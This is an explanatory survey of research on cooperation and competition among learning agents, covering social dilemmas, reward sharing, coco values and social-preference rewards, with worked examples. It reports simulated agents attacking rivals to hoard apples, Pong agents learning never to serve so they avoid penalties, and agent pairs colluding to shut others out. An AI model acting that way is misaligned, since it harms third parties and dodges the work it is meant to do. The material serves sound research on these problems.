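# Cooperation and competition in learning agents that interact with people

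## Background: learning agents with partly shared interests

A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour by trial and error. When it shares an environment with people or other learning agents, what each participant gets depends on what the others do, and their interests usually conflict in some ways and agree in others. Two drivers merging on a motorway both want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. If a program drives one of the cars, somebody has to decide how much weight it should give to the other driver's delay. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name "Cooperative AI" for research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This research draws largely on game theory and reinforcement learning.

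### Reinforcement learning and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a number (the reward), and repeats. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate how much future reward each action will lead to and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Others, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), change the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected.

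A Markov game extends this to several players. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it, the game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function and one payoff function per player. At each step all the players act at once. The transition function takes the current state and the joint action, meaning everyone's actions together, and gives the probability of each possible next state. Player i's long-run payoff from a starting state s₀ is

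$$V_i(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)\right]$$

Each player's total reward depends on every player's actions, but a player controls only its own. In most of the games below, each player also sees only part of the map.

"Payoff" here means what a player receives from the game. A designer may train the agent on a different number, called the reward, but the two are the same in this section's experiments unless stated otherwise.

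The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game, and the baseline for nearly everything that follows, is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its co-players (the other participants) as part of the environment. This environment keeps changing because the co-players are learning too. Du and colleagues list this non-stationarity among the main obstacles in the field, and it undermines the convergence guarantees that algorithms such as Q-learning have when a single agent learns alone. Independent learners also don't account for how their own actions change what a co-player learns.

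### Kinds of game

Games differ in how far the players' interests coincide. In a common-interest game, everyone receives the same payoff, and the difficulty is coordinating and working out whose action produced it. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is no reason to cooperate. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive games, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum page *Mixed Motive Settings* includes virtually all interactions between people in this class.

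Du and colleagues use a football team to show how little it takes to move a game from one class to another. Players who care only about winning will pass whenever passing makes a goal more likely. If each player also earns a bonus for every goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, because a player may now shoot when passing would be better for the team. The bonus is still roughly aligned with the team's aim. But if the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, private and collective interests directly conflict, and the team faces a social dilemma.

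In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each; if both defect, they get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher score whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

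Game theorists write T for the temptation payoff of defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
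- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The inequality T > R is called greed and P > S is called fear, though both terms describe payoffs, not feelings. The Prisoner's Dilemma above passes every test (the third by 6 to 5) and has both greed and fear. The table compares it with two other classic games, whose payoffs are taken from Leibo and colleagues.

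| Game | T | R | P | S | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | greed and fear |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | fear |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | greed |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure the partner will cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the only reason to defect is doubt about the partner. This matters for design because reassurance alone can solve a Stag Hunt, but not a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

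### From single actions to policies

In these small games cooperating is a single action, but in a Markov game it is hard to say which action would count as cooperating. A step to the left may be part of sharing a field of apples or part of lining up a shot at a rival, and only the longer pattern of behaviour distinguishes the two. Leibo and colleagues therefore label policies instead of actions. They choose a measure of social behaviour, such as how often a player fires at the other, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating and those above the higher one as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither group, because cooperativeness comes in degrees. They then play the policies against each other and average the long-run payoffs to estimate R, S, T and P. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the four conditions from at least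 one state.

The experiments used two games, each with two independent learners using deep Q-networks (Q-learning with a neural network as the estimator). In Gathering, players collect apples worth 1 each, and an apple reappears some time after a player takes it. Each player also has a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a set period. The only benefit of tagging a rival is having the apples to oneself during that period. After 40 million steps of training, agents seldom fired where apples were plentiful and fired often where apples came back slowly. Longer removal periods also made them more aggressive, presumably because a successful hit then gave them more time alone with the apples. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

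In Wolfpack, two "wolves" chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a payoff, and the payoff is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for capturing the prey together, or widening the radius, produced more joint captures. Under different settings, the measured payoffs matched each of the three games in the table.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by what is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully needs little attention to the other player, while hitting a moving rival needs a lot. In Wolfpack, hunting together is the behavior that takes skill. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that the more capable Gathering agents hit their rivals more often at every level of scarcity.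 In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily.

These networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units, so the size of any effect is little evidence about present systems. Later work adopted the method and the warning that two games with the same payoff table can teach learners quite different habits.

### Three test games

Much of the later evidence comes from three other games.

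Coins is a game for two players on a five-by-five board where coins of two colours appear, one colour belonging to each player. The original rules come from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. Agents trained selfishly in self-play (against a copy of themselves) learned to grab every coin. The match-up results in the paper imply scores per game of about 68 each for two cooperators, 2 each for two defectors, and, in a mixed pair, 109 for the defector and −56 for the cooperator. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one defector cuts the joint total from 136 to 53, and a second cuts it to 4.

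Clean Up is a public goods dilemma, in which someone must give up individual reward to provide something everyone shares. In the version used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five players collect apples, each giving a reward of 1, from a field whose water supply steadily fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop growing past a threshold. Each episode begins just past that threshold, so no apples grow until someone leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, while the players who stay in the field can collect the apples that grow as a result.

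In Commons Harvest, by contrast, players cooperate by holding back. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, and apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a widely used suite of such games, gives the chance of regrowth per step as 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The first three correspond to average waits of 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. A player alone has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but a player with others around has a reason to eat it sooner, since someone else may eat it first.

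In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied independent learners collecting apples from a map. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. A group did fairly well at first, while its members moved at random. After about 900 episodes they had become efficient enough to strip the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The total then recovered because the agents learned to tag one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them harvesting. A high group total is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless one also looks at how the group achieved it.

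Newer algorithms have not removed the problem. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents in fast versions of all three games, once with each agent receiving its own payoff and once with all of them sharing a single team reward. Average returns were 39 with individual payoffs and 164 with the shared reward in Coins, 67 and 420 in the open-map Commons Harvest, and 0 and 970 in Clean Up. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) again found that independent PPO learners rarely cleaned. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the rules vary. In Commons Harvest, for example, an agent hit by the beam loses 25 steps in Perolat and colleagues' version and 50 points in Mohamed and colleagues' version.

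The test for a dilemma has to be restated for games with more than two players. Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, which shows how one player's rewards for cooperating and for defecting change with the number of other players who cooperate. Fear means that defecting brings more reward when few others cooperate, and greed means that it brings more when many do. Researchers disagree about where Commons Harvest falls. Guo and colleagues find fear in it, although an agent does better to cooperate if all the others do. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that defecting brings more reward however many others defect. The findings probably differ partly because each team trained its own policies to represent "cooperate" and "defect". Whether a game is a sequential social dilemma depends on the choice of policies as well as the game, so a different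 choice can give a different answer.

### When the co-player is a person

In all these experiments the players learned together over millions of steps. People already have habits when they meet an agent, and no designer can retrain them to suit it. Lerer and Peysakhovich include this constraint in their problem by letting the agent practise without limit beforehand, but then having it play the game only once, with an unknown partner.

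In a simulation, a designer can read a co-player's reward and feed it to the agent, and several of the best-known methods for producing cooperation depend on this. Mohamed and colleagues object that such a signal seldom exists outside simulation, and that rival carmakers have no reason to report their vehicles' objectives to each other. A person's aims don't come as a number, so the agent has to infer what people want, and what they know, from what they do. One example in Dafoe and colleagues is a pedestrian who walks fast while looking at a phone and may not know that a car is there.

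People also adapt, faster than most learning algorithms, and they notice what they can get away with around a machine. They are also better than independent learners at resolving dilemmas. Perolat and colleagues cite laboratory games, similar to Commons Harvest, in which human participants often solved the problem by dividing the resource into territories. The collapse of simulated harvests is therefore not a reliable forecast of what mixed groups of people and learning agents will do.

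People can also stop dealing with a bad partner, which Lerer and Peysakhovich note is often the safe response in economic life. The apple-pickers lack that option. People can get hurt, too, whereas a tagged agent only loses 25 steps. The agent that fired learned to do so by trying it many times, and on a road that kind of learning would endanger other road users.

### Two directions of failure

An agent that interacts with others can cooperate too little, as happened with the stripped orchards and uncleaned rivers. These failures arose because each agent got better at collecting its own payoff, not because anyone programmed it to be hostile.

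An agent that always cooperates can fail in the opposite way, by being exploited. In Coins, it earns 68 with a partner like itself and −56 with a defector. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against it, that agent learned to exploit it. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent this, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expects them to build strategic agents that resist exploitation, as well as friendly ones. This makes the first failure more likely again.

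Cooperation that benefits the partners can also harm everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skills can be used to exclude people, and that some of the same skills are useful for coercion. In one variant of Commons Harvest, part of the Melting Pot suite, there are rooms full of apples that take two players to defend. To do well, a pair must trust each other, guard both entrances and harvest with restraint. The better they do this, the fewer apples the players outside can reach. Agents acting for different people are colluding when they cooperate at others' expense in this way.

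## Setting the balance in the reward, and measuring it

How much an agent cooperates depends partly on the reward it learns to maximise. Designers can change the reward without changing the rules of the game, so it is the most direct way to set the balance between cooperation and competition. However, designers can't easily know beforehand how large a change a particular game needs.

### Changing the reward in Pong

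An early experiment used Pong, the video game in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth across a screen. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) used a separate deep Q-network to control each paddle, and both networks learned independently from the screen image. The player who missed the ball always received −1, while the researchers varied the other player's reward for scoring across nine settings from +1 to −1. At +1 the game is zero-sum, as in ordinary Pong. At −1 both players lose the same amount whenever the ball goes out, so both benefit from keeping it in play. The settings in between are mixed-motive games.

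Each pair trained for 12.5 million steps and then played ten test games. The table gives the averages, and also the spread for paddle hits.

| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.6 ± 0.7 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
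| −0.25 | 5.2 ± 0.4 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 ± 543 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies lengthened abruptly, not in proportion to the change in reward. Lowering the reward for scoring from +1 to +0.5 made no clear difference to their length, and lowering it to 0 made them shorter. Between −0.5 and −0.75, the average jumped from 6 hits to 410 because, in some rallies, the agents moved both paddles to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball horizontally. The agents took occasional random actions, but a paddle at the edge could drift only one way, so the drift was easy to correct. Rallies that reached this arrangement could go on almost indefinitely, while the others ended soon, which explains the enormous spread in rally length.

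The two players had a reason to keep the ball in play long before the reward for scoring fell to −0.75. At +0.5, each point reduces their combined reward by 0.5, so equally good players lose 0.25 each on average and would both do better in an endless rally. They kept trying to score anyway. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that errors in the learning algorithm were partly responsible. In the zero-sum version, both networks predicted future rewards of around 0.5 in most positions, although two equal players should expect about zero. The researchers suggest that with better estimates, cooperation might have appeared at higher scoring rewards. The point at which behaviour changed therefore depended on the learning algorithm as well as the game, so a designer could not have worked it out from the rewards alone.

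The last column of the table shows that, as a side effect, the agents at 0 and below learned not to serve. After a point, the player who scored has to press a button to serve. An agent that never chooses to will still serve through a random action, after a little over 400 frames on average, and these agents took about that long or longer. No outcome of play could earn them anything, and every lost ball meant a one-point penalty for at least one of them. Even the agents that could keep a rally going for hundreds of hits avoided starting one. An agent that is penalized for mistakes and gets no reward for useful work can learn to avoid the work.

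### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

Pong has only two ways for a point to end, so the researchers could set the reward for each by hand. Reward exchange is a more general method. Each of n players keeps a share s of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R'_i = s\,R_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Here R_i is player i's total payoff from the game and R′_i is the reward it learns to maximise. At s = 1 everyone is selfish. At s = 1/n everyone receives the average of all the payoffs, which amounts to a team reward.

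Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) used this formula to measure how difficult a social dilemma is. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which cooperating is still the best choice whatever the others do. The lower this level, the more players need to share and the more strongly their interests conflict.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After the exchange, a player's reward is:

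| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5(1 − s) |
| Defect | 5s | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5s, so s must be below 0.6. Against a defector, it is better if 5(1 − s) > 1, so s must be below 0.8. Both conditions have to hold, which puts the self-interest level at 0.6. (At exactly 0.6 a player is indifferent, so in practice it would keep slightly less.)

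The 0.6 follows from the weights. A player who keeps 0.6 of its own payoff and receives 0.4 of the other's counts the other's losses two-thirds as much as its own. Defecting against a cooperator raises the player's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other player's by 3. Two-thirds of 3 is 2, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Psychologists write this kind of weight as an angle, the social value orientation (SVO), which here would be about 34°.

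For the Stag Hunt and Chicken payoffs given earlier, the level is 2/3 in both games. Greed sets the limit in Chicken, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but fear sets it in the Stag Hunt. A hunter whose partner defects gets 3(1 − s) by cooperating, which has to exceed the 1 it would get by defecting. The 2/3 overstates the conflict between the hunters, because the definition requires cooperation to be the better choice even for a player who expects the other to defect, while reassurance alone can solve a Stag Hunt without any sharing.

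In larger groups, how much reward players must share to support cooperation depends on who shares with whom. Suppose three players stand in a circle, and each can either gain 1 by defecting or give the next player 3 by cooperating. Each player keeps a fraction s of its own reward and shares the rest. If players divide the rest equally between the other two, a cooperator gets back half of 3(1 − s) and forgoes s, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when s is at most 0.6. If each player shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, a cooperator gets back all of 3(1 − s), and s can be as high as 0.75.

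A designer who trains all the agents can carry out the exchange in the training code. Separate parties need a currency that everyone values equally and a binding agreement, which they may refuse to sign. Willis and colleagues point out that in Chicken, a player who expects the other to give way can get 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to join a scheme that would leave it with 3. The level also doesn't measure fairness. If one player's payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are three times the other's, the exchange that secures cooperation can turn payoffs of 9 and 3 into 6 each, and the first player may well object.

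### Estimating the level by training

A Markov game has no table of payoffs from which to calculate the self-interest level. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by the same researchers, estimates it by experiment. A single agent first learns the game alone, and others join one at a time until the group is complete, with every agent training on its own payoff. The researchers then lower s in steps, training the group further at each step, and look for the point where the total payoff stops rising. They start with selfish agents because if even these stop behaving selfishly at some value of s, a selfish group is unlikely to persist at that value.

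They used PPO agents and repeated the procedure five times in each game. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents with selfish rewards harvested sustainably, but with five to seven agents the orchards collapsed. An agent that takes an apple gets all of it, while the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent bears less of that loss as the group grows.

These are the average totals for groups of seven near the turning point:

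| Share kept (s) | Weight of own apple relative to one co-player's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level is the largest s whose total is not significantly below the best total. It is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps a share of 0.29 counts its own apple two and a half times as much as any one co-player's, so it can harvest with restraint while remaining fairly selfish towards each individual.

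The difference between the two games is less certain than the ranges suggest. Commons Harvest has a sharp threshold, with the total nearly doubling between 0.33 and 0.29. In Clean Up the total rises gradually and is already at 90% of its maximum at 0.29. The researchers counted the 10% shortfall as significant because its p-value was 0.06 and their cut-off was 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same range.

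In recordings of Clean Up, three agents under selfish rewards cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only after pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its reward came from its share of what the other agents earned by picking them.

### Why a full team reward can do worse

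The researchers tested different amounts of reward sharing in new groups, whose members had each learned the game alone and had never met another agent. Selfish rewards again failed to produce cooperation. A full team reward produced it, but the groups that trained at the self-interest level did best in both games.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* offers two likely reasons. First, when seven agents receive the same reward, an agent that picks an apple gets as much for it as one that stood still, so neither can easily learn which of its actions helped. Second, some agents become "lazy" and contribute little, because the others' work already brings in the reward. An agent that keeps a larger share of its own reward gets a clearer signal about its own actions and has more reason to work. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not measure how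 much each agent contributed.

A team reward also doesn't guarantee good coordination. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a full team reward collected fewer apples in total than one agent did alone. All seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh followed the policy it had learned by itself. Still, Guo and colleagues' results showed that a team reward is usually far better than none in these games.

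### A game that only looked like a dilemma

The same study included a third game, Externality Mushrooms, with five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among the other four. This looks like a standard conflict between private and collective interest, and agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms.

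However, reward exchange did not help, and the total fell slightly as the agents shared more. The reason is that eating green mushrooms benefits even an entirely selfish agent in the long run. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and an agent that eats green ones receives 0.4 each time another agent eats one of the new ones. PPO did not learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later. Agents that had started alone and gained companions one by one did learn it, probably because a green mushroom gives the full 2 to a lone agent and 1 to each member of a pair.

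Selfish learners can therefore do poorly either because their interests conflict or because they have failed to find behaviour that would suit each of them. Sharing rewards more addresses only the first problem, and in the mushroom game it probably worsened the second by making the signal that each agent learned from less clear.

### The coco value: paying for a stronger position

Reward exchange applies one fixed share throughout a game. The coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", instead gives each player an amount that reflects the strength of its position. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed it in 2013 for two-player games. The method splits every outcome into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part, which add up to the original payoffs. The common-interest part is the average of the two payoffs, which each player receives. The zero-sum part is half the difference between the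 payoffs, which one player gains and the other loses.

Consider this lopsided version of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs | Common-interest part (each) | Zero-sum part (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 4 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 5 | 3 | −2, +2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 1 | 1.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |

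In the common-interest part, the players pick the best outcome, mutual cooperation, which is worth 4 to each. In the zero-sum part, each tries to beat the other. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, and player 1 finishes ahead by 0.5. The coco values are therefore 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for player 1 and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for player 2. To reach them, both players cooperate and collect 4 each, and player 2 makes a side payment of 0.5 to player 1.

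Both players end up better off than under mutual defection, where they would get 2 and 1. But player 2 pays 0.5 only because a breakdown would hurt it more than it would hurt player 1. If player 1 found a way to lower player 2's payoff under mutual defection from 1 to −1, player 1's advantage in the zero-sum part would rise to 1.5, and so would the side payment, even though neither player ever defects. Agents that settled on coco values would therefore have a reason to acquire ways of harming each other.

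The method has three main limits. It covers only two players. Their payoffs must be transferable, meaning that a unit taken from one player is worth a unit to the other. The players must also be able to make binding agreements, because otherwise player 2 could keep the 0.5, or defect after promising to cooperate. Gifts and contracts, which reward particular actions, have similar enforcement problems.

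### Coco-Q and Coco-S

Coco-Q extends the coco value to two-player Markov games. It works like ordinary Q-learning, except that it estimates the long-run payoff of every joint action for both players. In each state, it treats these estimates as a payoff table like the one above and calculates the coco values. It then uses those as the state's values when updating its estimates for earlier states.

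Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, show why this works well for two players. Let V₊ be the most that the two could earn together over the whole game, and V₋ the largest lead that player 1 could guarantee itself over player 2. Then

$$V_1=\tfrac12(V_+ + V_-),\qquad V_2=\tfrac12(V_+ - V_-)$$

In the example above, V₊ is 8 and V₋ is 1, which again gives 4.5 and 3.5. The calculation separates into a purely cooperative problem and a purely competitive one, and each has a single answer that repeated updating will reach.

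With three or more players, groups can also make threats. Chen and colleagues' extension, Coco-S, calculates how much more each possible coalition could get in each state than the remaining players if they all worked together against it. It then combines these figures into one number per player, the Harsanyi–Shapley value. The players take the joint action with the highest total payoff, and the side payment to each player is its value minus what that action would bring it. These payments always add up to zero.

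One of the test games is an escape room for three players. Two must hold a lever, losing 1 point each, while the third leaves through the door and receives 10. The total reward is 8, and because the players start in identical positions, Coco-S gives each of them 2.67. Whoever leaves therefore transfers 3.67 to each of the two who held the lever.

In another game, three players cross a grid to reach goals worth 100 each, and the game ends as soon as anyone arrives. One player starts closer than the others and could finish alone, leaving them with no goal reward. In the Coco-S solution, the two distant players pay the closer one to wait, and all three arrive together. After payments and movement penalties, the closer player has 186, most of the total, and the others have 50 each.

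Chen and colleagues define a second value, HS-S, which counts threats over the whole future instead of one step at a time. The two values are always equal for two players but can differ for three or more. In the grid game, HS-S gives 162 to the closer player and 62 to each of the others. Which value is fairer depends on the principles one starts from, so the fair side payment is not unique in larger groups.

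In these experiments, Coco-S settled on stable values in every game, whereas Correlated-Q, an older method based on a different notion of equilibrium, often failed to with more than two players. But the researchers gave every method the full rules of the game and everyone's payoffs. The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each extra player, although the researchers could estimate the values for 12 players from a random sample of coalitions. Neither Coco-Q nor Coco-S solves the problem of a human co-player whose payoffs the agent cannot observe.

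### The best algorithm depends on the reward

The choice of reward also affects which learning algorithm does best. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, present a set of twenty games in which agents cooperate and compete at the same time. ("Coopetition" is a business term for this, and one game is based on a joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels.) In each game, between two and six agents repeatedly choose how much to contribute. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms under three rewards:

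- **Private:** the agent's own payoff.
- **Integrated:** the agent's own payoff plus a weighted part of each co-player's.
- **Cooperative:** the average payoff of all the agents.

The weights in the integrated reward lie between 0 and 1 and can differ between partners. Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, while Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64, because Sony depended on Samsung's factories more than Samsung depended on Sony. Such weights reduce the motive to harm a partner but don't remove it. An agent with a weight of 0.64 still gains from taking 1 for itself if its partner loses less than about 1.56.

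Some of the algorithms are independent learners, and the others are centralised methods, which use all agents' observations during training, though each agent acts alone afterwards. In a game based on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner beat the best centralised method by 8.1% under the private reward, but trailed it by 1.7% under the integrated reward and by 3.5% under the cooperative one. Across all twenty games, switching from the private to the integrated reward changed which group led in 11, and in 9 of those the lead passed from independent learners to centralised methods.

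Some of these gaps are too small to support firm conclusions. In the five games about reciprocity, which include the App Store, the centralised methods led by 2.9% overall under the integrated reward, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. The rewards differed more in how often training failed. In a game based on the Apache open-source software project, three related algorithms ended in undefined values in all 78 runs whose reward included other agents' payoffs, but in only 4 of 39 runs with the private reward. Pant and Yu could not tell whether the cause was the link to other agents' payoffs or the size or variability of the rewards. Either way, a designer who makes a reward more cooperative should test the learning algorithm again, because success under a selfish reward is weak evidence that it will train properly under the new one.

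### One axis or two?

The Pong experiment and reward exchange both treat cooperation and competition as opposite ends of one scale. Splitting Pong's rewards as the coco value does shows that the experiment changed two quantities at once. As the reward for scoring fell from +1 to −1, the players' shared loss on each point grew from 0 to 1, while the amount the scorer won at the other's expense shrank from 1 to 0. This hardly matters in Pong, because doubling every reward leaves the best way to play unchanged, so only the ratio between the two quantities counts.

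A single scale works less well when players can cooperate and compete in separate ways. Two firms can invest heavily in a joint factory and still fight over its output, for example. Some researchers who study such alliances place each firm at a point between pure cooperation and pure competition, while others use two independent axes, so that a firm can be high on both or low on both. In the twenty games in Coopetition-Gym, an agent chooses only how much to contribute, so the games fit the one-axis view and cannot represent sabotage or price-cutting.

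Pant and Yu also tried a version of the Samsung–Sony game in which each agent decides how much to invest and, separately, how much of the joint proceeds to grab, on a scale from 0 to 1. One algorithm, an independent version of soft actor-critic, grabbed more when grabbing was profitable and less when it shrank the common pool. Where grabbing shrank the pool least, raising the profit from it from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the amount the agent took from about 0.06 to 0.42. Independent PPO stopped grabbing altogether under most conditions. Pant and Yu attribute this to poor exploration, which means that the agent failed to discover that grabbing was profitable and might start again if it later did.

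## Giving agents social preferences

Reward exchange moves payoffs between agents, so separate parties have to agree to it. A designer who controls only one agent can still add a term to that agent's reward that depends on how the others are doing or what they do. Most such terms copy a motive that economists or psychologists have measured in people.

### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike having less than others and also, to some degree, dislike having more. Hughes and colleagues used their formula as a reward for learning agents. With N players and payoffs r, agent i is trained on

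$$R'_i = r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The weight α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 for cooperating if the guilt penalty β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5α and defecting still yields 1. A guilt penalty above 0.4 therefore removes greed but leaves fear, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

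In a Markov game, players receive their payoffs at different moments, so the agents compare running totals that fade over time:

$$e_i^t=\gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1}+r_i^t$$

Here λ sets how fast old payoffs fade. Because an apple stays in the total for many steps, even a small weight can add up to a large penalty. If γλ were 0.95, an agent that stayed ahead of everyone would lose 20β in penalties for each apple, so a β of 0.05 would cancel the apple's value.

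Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents. In Clean Up, guilt worked well, with two agents consistently cleaning the river and a high total score for the group. Envy did not help there, since punishing a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could keep the whole group from stripping the orchard by firing a beam that took 50 points from its target and 1 from itself. These lost points offset much of the group's gain. Guilt and envy both worked by turning the long-run harm of defecting into an immediate penalty, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed that penalty.

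The guilty agents sustained cooperation in Clean Up only when most of the group had the guilt penalty, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as "quite exploitable". The weights are also hard to set. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents everyone's true payoffs in Clean Up, a strong guilt penalty stopped them eating apples, because an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. In Commons Harvest, their inequity-averse agents with access to true payoffs either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their group total averaged −1,935.

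### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent's SVO into its reward as a target. The agent first works out its reward angle, which compares the others' average payoff with its own:

$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),\qquad R'_i=r_i-w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta\bigr|$$

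Suppose the agent's recent payoff is 3 and the others average 1. The reward angle is arctan(1/3), or 18.4°. If the target is 45°, the gap is 26.6°, or 0.46 radians. Multiplying the gap in radians by a w of 0.2, one of the settings used in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.09 per step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, this would cancel the reward from about 93 apples.

McKee and colleagues' approach differs from treating SVO as a weight on other people's payoffs. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, uses a weighted sum of own and others' payoffs for the altruistic part of its reward. With equal weights, a payoff of 3 for the agent and 1 for the other player is as good as 2 each. McKee and colleagues' 45° agent is penalized for that 3 and 1 split, and equally for the reverse, so its preference is closer to inequity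 aversion than to general concern for others.

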